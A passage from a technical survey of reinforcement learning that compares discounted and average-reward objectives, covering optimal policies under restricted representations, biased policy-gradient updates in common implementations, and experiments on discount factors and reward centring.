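Another reply is that a policy may not have a single average reward either, as with the recruits in the army and the navy. In a simpler example, an agent starts in one of two traps that look alike and can never leave. Action x gives a reward of 1 per step in the first trap and 0 in the second, and action y does the reverse. An agent that chooses x with probability p has an average reward of p in the first trap and 1 − p in the second, so no policy is best from both.

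The discounted values are these averages divided by 1 − γ, so neither criterion has a best policy at any discount factor. Given a start distribution, both criteria rank the policies the same way, and x is better under both if the first trap is the more likely start.

Naik and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that a policy's long-run distribution is the same from every starting state, which they describe as a mild condition. Their claim that the weighting of states becomes unimportant as γ approaches 1 relies on the same assumption. In the two-trap example, the weights matter as much at γ = 0.999 as at γ = 0.5.

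In his doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Continuing Problems Using Average Reward*, Naik (2024) acknowledges the difficulty. He describes a policy that earns 1 per step if the agent starts in one loop and −1 if it starts in another, and he rules out such cases for convenience. He argues that they make only the formal definition of an optimal policy awkward, and that a learning algorithm would have no trouble with them because it would do its best in whichever part of the problem it was in.

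This is a good answer for the traps. An agent in the first trap soon learns that x yields reward, and what would have been best in the second doesn't affect its reward. The answer doesn't work for a discounted agent in the problem with A and B, because the agent changes state at every step. At γ = 0.5, x is best as seen from A, and one step later y is best as seen from B. With average reward, the conflict is between agents with different starts, but with discounting it can also arise between successive steps of the same agent, which makes it harder to dismiss.

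In searching for a best policy, Naik assumes that the problem is communicating. This guarantees the same best average from every start for an agent with a full table, but not for a restricted agent. Suppose that two towns look alike to the agent, and that living in one gives a reward of 2 a year and living in the other gives 3, whatever the agent does. The agent can stay or move, so the problem is communicating. If it always stays, it averages 2 or 3, depending on where it starts. Because the towns look alike, it must move with the same probability in both. If that probability is positive, it spends half its time in each town and averages 2.5. Moving is therefore better if it starts in the poorer town, and staying is better if it starts in the richer one. A full table would let the agent leave the poorer town and stay in the richer one, for an average of 3 from either start.

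A condition on the decision problem thus does not always carry over to the representable policies. Ranking those policies by average reward without a start distribution requires each policy's average reward to be the same from every starting state. This holds if each representable policy has a single closed group of states.

### Averages with no highest value

There may be no highest score even when every policy has a single score. Naik and colleagues conclude that average reward always has an optimal representable policy, because one number per policy ranks them all, whatever the representation. This conclusion holds for a finite set of policies but can fail for an infinite set, just as there is no largest number below 1.

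Sometimes the lack of a best policy is harmless. Neural network policies usually give every action a positive probability. In the problem with A and B, such a network can choose y with probability 0.99 or 0.9999 but never exactly 1, so its average reward can get arbitrarily close to 0.75 without reaching it. The same happens with discounting. In both cases, policies near the limit are almost as good as the limit itself.

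Another example is less harmless. Two states look alike, so the agent must use the same probability q of "go" in both. It starts in the first state, where neither action pays and "go" moves it to the second state for good. In the second state, "go" pays 0 and not going pays 1, so the agent earns 1 − q per step on average there.

With any q above 0, the agent eventually reaches the second state, so its average reward is 1 − q. With q = 0.1 it averages 0.9, and with q = 0.01 it averages 0.99. A smaller q is better as long as it stays above 0, but at q = 0 the agent never leaves the first state and averages 0. So no q is best, even though all of them can be ranked by average reward.

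Discounting puts a price on the wait in the first state. From there, the discounted value is

V = γq(1 − q) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γq))

This is 0 at q = 0 and q = 1 and positive in between, so it has a maximum for every γ above 0. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best q as √(1 − γ)/(1 + √(1 − γ)).

| γ | Best q | Discounted value from the first state | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.240 | 5.2 | 0.760 |
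| 0.99 | 0.091 | 81.8 | 0.909 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0099 | 9,802 | 0.990 |

As γ approaches 1, the best q approaches 0 and its average reward approaches 1, but the policy with q = 0 earns nothing. The earlier example, in which the agent could always gain by taking one more step before stopping, showed the same pattern but needed infinitely many states. Here two states are enough, because the agent chooses from a continuous range of policies and can't treat the two states differently.

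Montúfar and Rauh explain when this can happen. Discounting gives little weight to rewards far in the future, and a small change in the policy only slightly changes the state probabilities over any fixed number of early steps. The discounted score for a given start distribution is therefore continuous in the policy. The set of all memoryless policies is closed and bounded, so this continuous score reaches a maximum on it.

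They prove the same for average reward if two conditions hold under every policy: the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probability of being in each state converges over time. They also show that, under these conditions, any limit of the best discounted policies as γ approaches 1 has the best average reward. They warn that without the conditions, a small change in policy can make the average reward jump, and a best policy need not exist.

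In the example with "go", the agent can never return to the first state. Suppose instead that every step in the second state carries a 1 per cent chance of falling back. A very small q now means a long wait after every fall, and the average reward becomes q(1 − q)/(q + 0.01), which peaks at about 0.82 when q ≈ 0.09. This is nearly the same q that is optimal under discounting at γ = 0.99, which fits the earlier equation, since a discount factor of 0.99 acts like a 1 per cent chance of a restart.

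The undiscounted total reward can jump in a similar way. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the example of an agent that does best by staying where it is forever, for a total of 0. Any positive probability of leaving makes the expected total −1, because the agent is certain to leave eventually. The paper contrasts this with the discounted value, which always changes smoothly with the policy. If the agent receives a reward of −1 when it leaves, and leaves with probability 0.001 per step, the discounted value at γ = 0.9 is only about −0.01.

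A gradient method needs a score that changes smoothly with the policy, so in this respect a discounted value with a start distribution is a better objective than average reward. Gaubert and colleagues point out that both average reward and bias can jump as the policy changes. The earlier example of the machine that can break for good has such a jump, but its best policy is on the side with the higher reward.

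### Discounting as a route to far-sighted policies

Dewanto and Gallagher defend discounting as a tool for finding a policy that someone with no preference for early rewards would want. When γ is above the Blackwell threshold, a discounted-optimal policy meets every criterion in Veinott's series, in both unichain and multichain problems.

Where every state is recurrent under every policy, they instead prefer to maximize average reward directly, which saves the designer from searching for a threshold. Their defence also assumes a full table, which is the larger limitation for function approximation. In the problem with X and Y, the best policies from X and from Y differ at every discount factor, so no memoryless policy is Blackwell-optimal among the representable ones, and the threshold that the defence relies on doesn't exist.

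Averaging discounted values over a start distribution can restore the threshold, at least for a finite set of policies. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* uses this average to compare the policies in a restricted class, and bounds the discount factor above which their order stays fixed. The proof extends the polynomial argument of Grand-Clément and Petrik. Multiplying the difference between two policies' scores by a common denominator of the starting probabilities still leads to a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, which can't be zero too close to γ = 1.

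For example, if the agent in the problem with A and B starts in A with probability 0.9, x is better below γ = 0.6 and y is better above it. The proof doesn't cover the full range of memoryless policies for X and Y, because it requires the transition probabilities to have a common denominator, and probabilities that vary continuously have none. An agent that starts in X has a different best policy at each γ above 1/3.

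### How others have taken up the claim

Naik's later position is milder than the 2019 paper's. In his thesis he accepts that, with a full table, a discounted algorithm can in theory find a policy with the best average reward if γ is large enough. He objects that the common algorithms tend to become unstable at such discount factors. One of the thesis's main contributions is improving discounted algorithms by subtracting an estimate of the average reward from every reward. He tests this method with both tables and function approximation.

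That project makes sense if the 2019 claim that discounting and function approximation are incompatible concerns only the definition of the goal, and discounting is still allowed as part of a method. The 2019 paper explicitly leaves open a role for discounting inside an algorithm.

*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) also repeats the claim in its strong form, citing it as a reason to avoid discounting when an agent has to satisfy rules about endless behaviour, such as a rule that a robot must keep returning to a charging station forever. Its method combines the decision problem with a small automaton that tracks progress on the rule, then maximizes average reward.

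Kazemi and colleagues' work also shows a drawback of average reward. Even if the original problem is communicating, the combined problem may not be, and average-reward learning then loses its guarantee. They therefore design the automaton so that the combined problem stays communicating. Discounted theory wouldn't need that condition, but in their experiments average reward was more effective than the competing discounted methods on tasks without resets. Those results support their choice better than the claim about optimization problems does, since they could avoid that difficulty by fixing a start distribution.

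*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), an economic study of sellers' pricing algorithms, uses the argument in a similar way. It adopts average reward because discounted values only partly order the policies, and it defines the optimal policy as the best representable one. Its state varies continuously, so a full table is impossible. Average reward orders the policies if their averages don't depend on the starting state. This ordering alone doesn't guarantee that any policy attains the highest average, as the example with "go" shows.

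### Theorems and preferences

A restricted set of policies can lack a policy that is best from every state. A finite discounted problem always has a best memoryless policy if the start distribution is fixed. Both results are theorems, but neither determines how much weight a designer should give to the start of the agent's life.

On that question, Naik and colleagues appeal to what they see as the field's purpose. They argue that agents in the real world live one long life and should learn to spend their time where they can earn large rewards. They add that many tasks with very long episodes are episodic in name only. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that experimenters usually report the undiscounted total reward over a fixed number of steps, even for agents trained with discounting. Because the number of steps is fixed, that total is proportional to the average reward per step. An experimenter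 who judges agents this way has little reason to prefer the policy with the higher discounted value from the start.

These reasons are weaker when an interest rate or a risk of failure determines γ. In such cases, the system's state when it goes into service also provides a natural start distribution.

Singh and colleagues concede that their definition of an optimal policy is "somewhat arbitrary", because saving computation is the only justification for excluding policies that change over time. In the problem with X and Y, an agent that alternates between the two actions loses 1 at most once and then receives 1 at every step, while the best memoryless policy averages 0. Remembering the last action takes one bit of memory, and in this problem it raises reward far more than the right choice between discounting and average reward does.

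## What discounted learning algorithms reach in practice

The thresholds so far apply to exact solutions, but a learning algorithm has only noisy samples and a limited number of steps. It can end up with a low average reward either because the discounted-optimal policy itself has a low average or because the algorithm fails to find that policy. In the two-choice problem, an agent that goes left at γ = 0.8 has learned the discounted-optimal policy. An agent that goes left at γ = 0.99 hasn't, because going right has the higher discounted value there. Both average 0.2 instead of 0.4, so the average reward alone isn't enough to tell which failure occurred. Many popular algorithms make the two failures even harder to tell apart, because they discount rewards without following the gradient of the discounted value.

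### The weights that implementations leave out

Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, compare two policy-gradient updates for tasks that end: the correct one, which moves the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the discounted value fastest, and the one that programmers usually implement. Write ψₜ for the parameter change that makes the action at step t more likely, and Qₜ for the expected discounted return that follows this action. The gradient of the discounted value is then

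E[ψ₀Q₀ + γψ₁Q₁ + γ²ψ₂Q₂ + …]

Discounting enters twice here. Inside each Q, it shrinks rewards that come long after the action. Outside, the factor γᵗ shrinks the influence of actions that come late in the episode. The usual implementations keep the discounting inside Q and drop the outer factor:

E[ψ₀Q₀ + ψ₁Q₁ + ψ₂Q₂ + …]

Omitting the outer factor is attractive because an agent that used it would learn almost nothing from the later part of a long episode. At γ = 0.99, the factor is about 0.00004 at step 1,000.

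Nota and Thomas reviewed all eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library, including the widely used PPO and SAC. All eight omit the outer factor, and only one of the original papers mentions the omission. Two of the papers wrongly present the result as a gradient.

Nota and Thomas prove that the shortened update is not, in general, the gradient of any function, using a problem with two decisions. In the first state, the agent continues with probability p and otherwise ends the episode. In the second, it collects a reward of 1 with probability q and otherwise gets nothing. The shortened update has component γq for p and component p for q.

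If these were the slopes of a hill, any two routes between the same points would gain the same height. Suppose p and q both rise from 0.1 to 0.9, with γ = 0.5:

- Raising p first gains 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04, and raising q then gains 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The total is 0.76.
- Raising q first gains 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and raising p then gains 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36. The total is 0.44.

Both routes gain 0.80 at γ = 1, but their gains differ at every γ below 1, so no function has these slopes as its gradient when γ is below 1. The formal proof compares the mixed second derivatives, which would have to be equal if such a function existed. The omission does no harm in this problem, because both slopes are positive and the agent still moves towards p = q = 1, the best policy.

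It does harm in another of their examples, where the discount factor is 0 and the agent must choose the red action with the same probability p in every state. In the first state, red brings 1 and green brings −1. In the second, red brings −2 and then 100, while green brings 2 and then −100. Always choosing red gives the highest immediate reward, 1, and the highest total, 99.

With γ = 0, the correct gradient counts only the first state, where red is better by 2. The shortened update also gives full weight to the second state, where green seems better by 4 because γ = 0 leaves out the 100. Red's net advantage in the update is therefore 2 − 4 = −2, so every update makes green more likely. As p approaches 0, the discounted return approaches −1 and the total approaches −99, which are the lowest values any policy can reach.

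In this problem the update points the right way once γ exceeds 0.01, but Nota and Thomas note that longer tasks can produce the same failure at 0.99 or higher. For example, if the second state comes 100 steps after the first and the rewards of 100 and −100 are delayed by 1,000 steps, then at γ = 0.99 the delayed reward of 100 is worth only 0.004 from the second state. The correct gradient is proportional to about 2 − 0.37 × 4 = 0.5, which favours red. The shortened update is proportional to about 2 − 4 = −2, which favours green, although the totals are still 99 for red and −99 for green.

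Both examples use exact updates, averaged over all episodes under the current policy. In an October 2026 revision, Nota and Thomas stress that their theorem doesn't directly cover algorithms such as SAC, which learns from stored experience, or PPO, which improves a temporary objective for each batch of data. They acknowledge that methods without the outer factor work well in practice but leave the reason as an open question. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the shortened update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted total.

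### What the shortened update loses in tasks that never end

In a task that never ends, dropping the outer factor weights every step equally. The resulting update is the truncated gradient of average reward, which sends the agent left in the two-choice problem whenever γ is below 0.841.

That contradicts the claim, made in the paper that introduced SAC, that discounted policy gradients typically optimize average reward and that the discount merely reduces variance. Nota and Thomas trace the claim to an analysis that supports it only for one family of methods and under an extra condition.

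Kakade's *Optimizing Average Reward Using Discounted Rewards* (2001) proves that the biased gradient is the exact gradient of a related discounted problem. In one such problem, the agent starts from the current policy's on-policy distribution, and this start distribution stays fixed while the policy changes. The discount weights then contribute only a constant factor, as in Sutton and Barto's proof.

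Kakade also bounds the quality of the optima that these gradients find. Boone's inequality gives a similar bound, by nearly the same argument as for discounted-optimal policies. If a policy is optimal for the discounted problem that starts from its own on-policy distribution, its average reward is at most (1 − γ)H below that of the best policy, where H is again the span of that best policy's bias.

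H is small if the best policy soon forgets where it started. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and any difference in state probabilities between two starting points at least halves every τ steps. Two starts can then differ by at most 1 per step for the first τ steps, 1/2 per step for the next τ, and so on, which adds up to at most 2τ. The loss in average reward is therefore at most

2(1 − γ)τ

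With τ = 10, the bound is 0.2 at γ = 0.99 and 0.02 at γ = 0.999. The time τ is a kind of mixing time, and the bound is useful only when 1/(1 − γ) is much longer than τ. The bound also assumes that the agent has found the best policy for its discounted problem, but a gradient method may stop at a local optimum.

### Why the wrong discount factor can work better

Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, tested the mismatch on simulated robots with PPO, which trains an actor to choose actions and a critic to estimate values. They left out the outer factor and gave the critic a γ of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 or 1. Episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps, and the score was the undiscounted total reward. Each learning curve averages 30 runs at the best learning rate found for that setting. The best γ was always below 1, and setting γ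 to 1 usually lowered the score.

Because every episode ends, γ = 1 matches the score exactly. Any lower γ gives the critic the wrong target in principle, so its advantage can only come from easier learning. Few experiments separate the effect of the criterion from the effect of optimization this clearly.

Part of the advantage of discounting comes from reduced noise. The critic learns from sums of up to 1,000 rewards. If each reward carried independent noise with a variance of 1, the undiscounted sum of 1,000 rewards would have a variance of 1,000, while the discounted sum at γ = 0.99 would have a variance of about 50.

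To test whether noise was the full explanation, Zhang and colleagues instead trained the critic on one-step targets, which combine the immediate reward and the estimated value of the next state. This improved the results for γ = 1 on four tasks, but a γ below 1 still worked better. They then gave the critic additional sampled transitions, which should reduce noise further. The extra samples did almost no harm at γ = 0.99 but significantly reduced performance on four of six tasks at γ = 1.

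Zhang and colleagues infer that the critic's estimates for unfamiliar states get worse as γ rises to 1, because a longer horizon makes it harder for the network to learn useful features of the states. They also report evidence for this explanation from critics trained to predict the undiscounted total reward over a fixed number of steps, which shortens the horizon without discounting.

The outer factor does matter when early and late steps call for different behaviour. Zhang and colleagues built tasks in which the reward changes sign after a certain step, with the discounted return as the true goal. On these tasks, the update with the outer factor did better than the update without it.

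A similar trade-off arises in tasks with sparse rewards. Dewanto and Gallagher cite Petrik and Scherrer's 2008 argument that a γ below the Blackwell threshold is likely to help there, because it removes more error from the estimated values than it adds by being the wrong discount factor. An error of 0.01 in each one-step prediction can add up to 0.01/(1 − γ), which is 0.1 at γ = 0.9 but 10 at γ = 0.999.

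Petrik and Scherrer also bound how much the optimal values can change when γ is below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.99, a γ of 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, the change can be as large as 90. But because the bound compares values, it gives little information about policies. If every step brings a reward of 1 whatever the agent does, the value falls from 100 to 10, a change of exactly 90, even though all policies are equally good.

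### Learning speed on a grid

Dewanto and Gallagher trained Q-learning on one of their grid tasks with restarts, a 25-by-25 grid where moves sometimes slip in an unintended direction. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives a reward of -1. For several discount factors, they compared the average reward of the learned policies with the best possible average.

The critical discount factor was estimated empirically at about 0.83. Agents learned more slowly when γ was higher and ended up with worse policies when it was lower. Around 0.83, they learned quickly and their final average reward was at or close to the best.

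Optimization is slow at high γ even when the model is fully known, because each sweep of value iteration is guaranteed only to reduce the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. Halving the error can take 69 sweeps at γ = 0.99 and 693 at γ = 0.999. An algorithm that must learn from samples also faces more noise at high γ, because its returns depend on more future steps.

The losses at low γ seem to come from the discounted criterion, but they may also come from the learner's trouble detecting the goal from far away. Without slips, heading straight for the goal would be discounted-optimal at every γ above 0, because arriving sooner always replaces a penalty with something better. With slips, the best route may depend on γ. Detecting the goal is hard because values barely change between cells far from it. Without slips, the values of two cells 47 and 48 moves from the goal would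 differ by about 0.00009 at γ = 0.83 and by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ at γ = 0.5. Random slips could easily hide such differences.

One could settle the matter by solving the grid exactly at each γ and calculating the average reward of the resulting policies. Any loss in those policies would come from the criterion, and any further loss in the learned policies would come from learning.

Dewanto and Gallagher mapped the two objectives for a chain, a taxi problem and a grid whose edges wrap around. The maps involve no learning, so every difference between them is due to the criterion. The discounted map starts to resemble the average-reward map when γ is near the critical value, well before γ gets extremely close to 1. On the wrap-around grid, the best policy in the mapped region has an average reward of 0.208, about 7 per cent below the best deterministic policy's 0.224, so the map leaves out at least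 one better policy.

Experience with one task is little help in choosing γ for another. In three families of small problems, Dewanto and Gallagher found that the critical value of γ changed in complicated ways with the number of states or with a constant in the rewards.

### Robots and games without time limits

The broadest recent test is *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* by Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025). They turned standard robot simulations and Atari games into 21 tasks without time limits. They trained four discounted algorithms (DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO) on the robots and a fifth, DQN, on the games, and scored them by average reward. They ran each combination ten times, for 3 million steps per run on the robots and 5 million on the games. For each algorithm, they reported the settings with the best final score.

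Five of the robot tasks never reset the robot at all. On three of these, no algorithm learned a reasonable policy in most runs. Wan and colleagues then added random resets, with a probability of 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001 per step, and took the best of the three. The percentages show how much the final average reward improved, measured from the level of a random policy:

| Task | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
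|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 370 | 465 | 1,384 | 9 |
| Humanoid standing up | 35 | 47 | 201 | 13 |
| Ant | 37 | 46 | 150 | 34 |
| Reacher | – | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Pusher | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

DDPG did worse than a random policy on Reacher without resets, so the percentage is meaningless there. The comparison is slightly uneven, since resets change the task and taking the best of three variants favours them. But a reset gives no reward itself and puts the humanoid back on the floor, so the large gains most likely reflect better policies.

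In a typical run without resets, the humanoid stayed in a small set of poor positions for a long time. It could have escaped, but the agent didn't explore enough to find out how. A better discount factor might not have helped, because an agent can't learn the value of positions it has never reached.

The swimmer scored poorly for a different reason. The angle of its front segment drifted from 0 to −50 radians, or about eight full turns, over a million steps, so the network kept receiving values outside the range it had trained on. Wan and colleagues replaced each angle with the equivalent one between −π and π, and the average reward rose by 1,608 per cent for DDPG, 347 per cent for TD3 and 1,027 per cent for SAC. The change altered neither the dynamics nor the rewards, so the best policies under both criteria stayed the same, and the earlier poor scores were failures of learning.

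In another five robot tasks, the simulation resets the robot and applies a penalty of 10 when it falls or flips over. Agents trained on this continuing version scored better on it than agents trained on the ordinary episodic version. The agents trained on the continuing version fell more often but earned more reward between falls.

The gap here comes from how the task handles a fall. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 5 per step at γ = 0.99, so its discounted future reward is about 500. If a fall ends the episode, the robot loses all 500. If it starts again instead, it loses 10 plus whatever reward it misses while getting back up to speed. An agent can therefore become too cautious at any γ if its training task leaves out everything after the reset.

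Raising the penalty reduced the number of resets and sometimes increased the overall reward. A larger penalty can't improve the best attainable average, so the agents must have been falling short of it before, though the result doesn't show why. The penalty may have made good behaviour easier to learn, or compensated for a discount factor that gave too little weight to the later consequences of a fall.

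### Large discount factors and shifted rewards

Wan and colleagues found that all the algorithms performed badly when the discount factor was large, and also when the same constant was added to every reward. Adding a constant is a cleaner test of learning because it doesn't change how either criterion ranks policies in a task that never ends. For example, adding 10 to every reward raises every discounted value by 1,000 at γ = 0.99. Any drop in performance beyond the shift itself must therefore come from learning.

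Changing γ is less conclusive, because the discounted-optimal policy can change too. Where an exact solution is impractical, one could evaluate each learned policy at several discount factors from the same starting states. If the policy trained at γ = 0.99 has a higher discounted value at γ = 0.999 than the policy trained at γ = 0.999, the second learner failed to find a policy that was better by its own criterion. If each policy is better at the γ it was trained with, the difference in their average rewards could be due to the criterion.

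The method from Naik's thesis, which also appears in *Reward Centering* (2024), removes the shared constant by subtracting an estimate of the average reward from every reward. In the expansion of the discounted value, this takes out the term g/(1 − γ) and leaves the bias and the remainder. For the car owner who always replaces an old car, the average is 3, and the values change as follows:

| γ | New car | Old car | New car, centred | Old car, centred |
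|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 31.58 | 28.42 | 1.58 | −1.58 |
| 0.99 | 301.51 | 298.49 | 1.51 | −1.51 |
| 0.999 | 3,001.50 | 2,998.50 | 1.50 | −1.50 |

Centring lets a network represent a value difference of 3 with small numbers at any γ, instead of having to learn values around 3,000 accurately enough to preserve that difference.

Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. So if centring improves the score at the same γ, the original problem was in learning, which makes centring a good diagnostic test. Because the ranking stays the same, centring can't correct a γ that is too low. In the two-choice problem at γ = 0.8, a centred learner with accurate estimates still goes left.

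According to Wan and colleagues, DQN did badly in the 2024 experiments with large discount factors (γ) or shifted rewards on two small tasks, balancing a pendulum and catching a falling object. With centring, γ mainly affected learning speed, and final performance didn't get worse as γ approached 1.

On their own larger tasks, Wan and colleagues found that centring significantly improved many results and left the others about the same. It also made the algorithms insensitive to constants added to the rewards. Performance still fell at large discount factors, but much less sharply than without centring. The size of the average-reward term therefore explains only part of the difficulty. Plausible causes of the rest are noise over long horizons and the difficulty of learning useful features, which Zhang and colleagues identified in episodic tasks.

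Estimating the average reward is harder for algorithms that learn from stored experience, since much of it comes from older policies with different averages. Wan and colleagues therefore preferred an estimate that uses the same prediction errors as the value estimates. A plain moving average of past rewards helped less, but they were surprised that it helped at all. It may have helped because even a rough estimate removes most of the part that all the values share. If the true average is 1 and the estimate is 0.9, centring at γ = 0.99 reduces that shared part from 100 to 10. A third method, which used the values of selected reference states, helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

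### Average-reward algorithms against discounted ones

Other researchers dropped γ and rewrote deep learning algorithms for average reward. Wan and colleagues list four such studies from 2021 to 2024, the first by Zhang and Ross. All four reported improvements over the discounted versions of the algorithms on simulated robots. *EVAL* (2025) also describes earlier average-reward algorithms as better than discounted ones on these tasks. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) proposes a version of SAC without discounting.

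Scoring by average reward puts a discounted algorithm at a disadvantage if its γ is below the average-reward threshold. But a higher score for an average-reward algorithm doesn't prove that the discounted algorithm's γ was too low, because average-reward methods typically also benefit from centring, which means subtracting the average reward from the rewards. A fairer comparison would use a discounted algorithm with centring. If centring closes the gap at the same γ, the criterion wasn't the cause. If a gap remains, one can raise γ and see whether it narrows, although learning is harder at high γ, and this may offset the gain from a better criterion.

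In Kazemi and colleagues' comparison on rules about endless behaviour, the design of the automaton also accounts for part of their method's advantage. They attribute the earlier methods' failures in tasks without resets to combined problems that were no longer communicating, where an agent can get stuck for good whichever criterion it uses. When they allowed the earlier methods resets, their own method was only competitive in training time, though it needed no resets.

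*Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* presents an algorithm that learns the average reward separately and keeps a discount factor for the remaining values. The algorithm found the optimal policy on all three test problems, including a queue where the agent decides which customers to admit, while standard discounted learning did not. These problems are small, so the result is better evidence about the mechanism than about large tasks.

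The algorithm is also designed to use a low discount factor. In one example, the agent chooses between two loops with the same average reward of 1. The left loop gives a reward of 2 and then 0, and the right loop gives 0 and then 2. Left is better at every γ because the reward comes sooner. Going right once and left from then on lowers the discounted value by 2(1 − γ), which is 0.4 at γ = 0.8 but only 0.002 at γ = 0.999, where the ordinary discounted values are around 1,000.

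After fewer than 10,000 steps at γ = 0.999, the algorithm's estimates were 0.493 for left and 0.492 for right, too close to reliably show which action was better. At γ = 0.8, they were 0.555 and 0.145. The algorithm therefore uses the high discount factor to rule out actions with a lower bias and the low factor to choose among those that remain.
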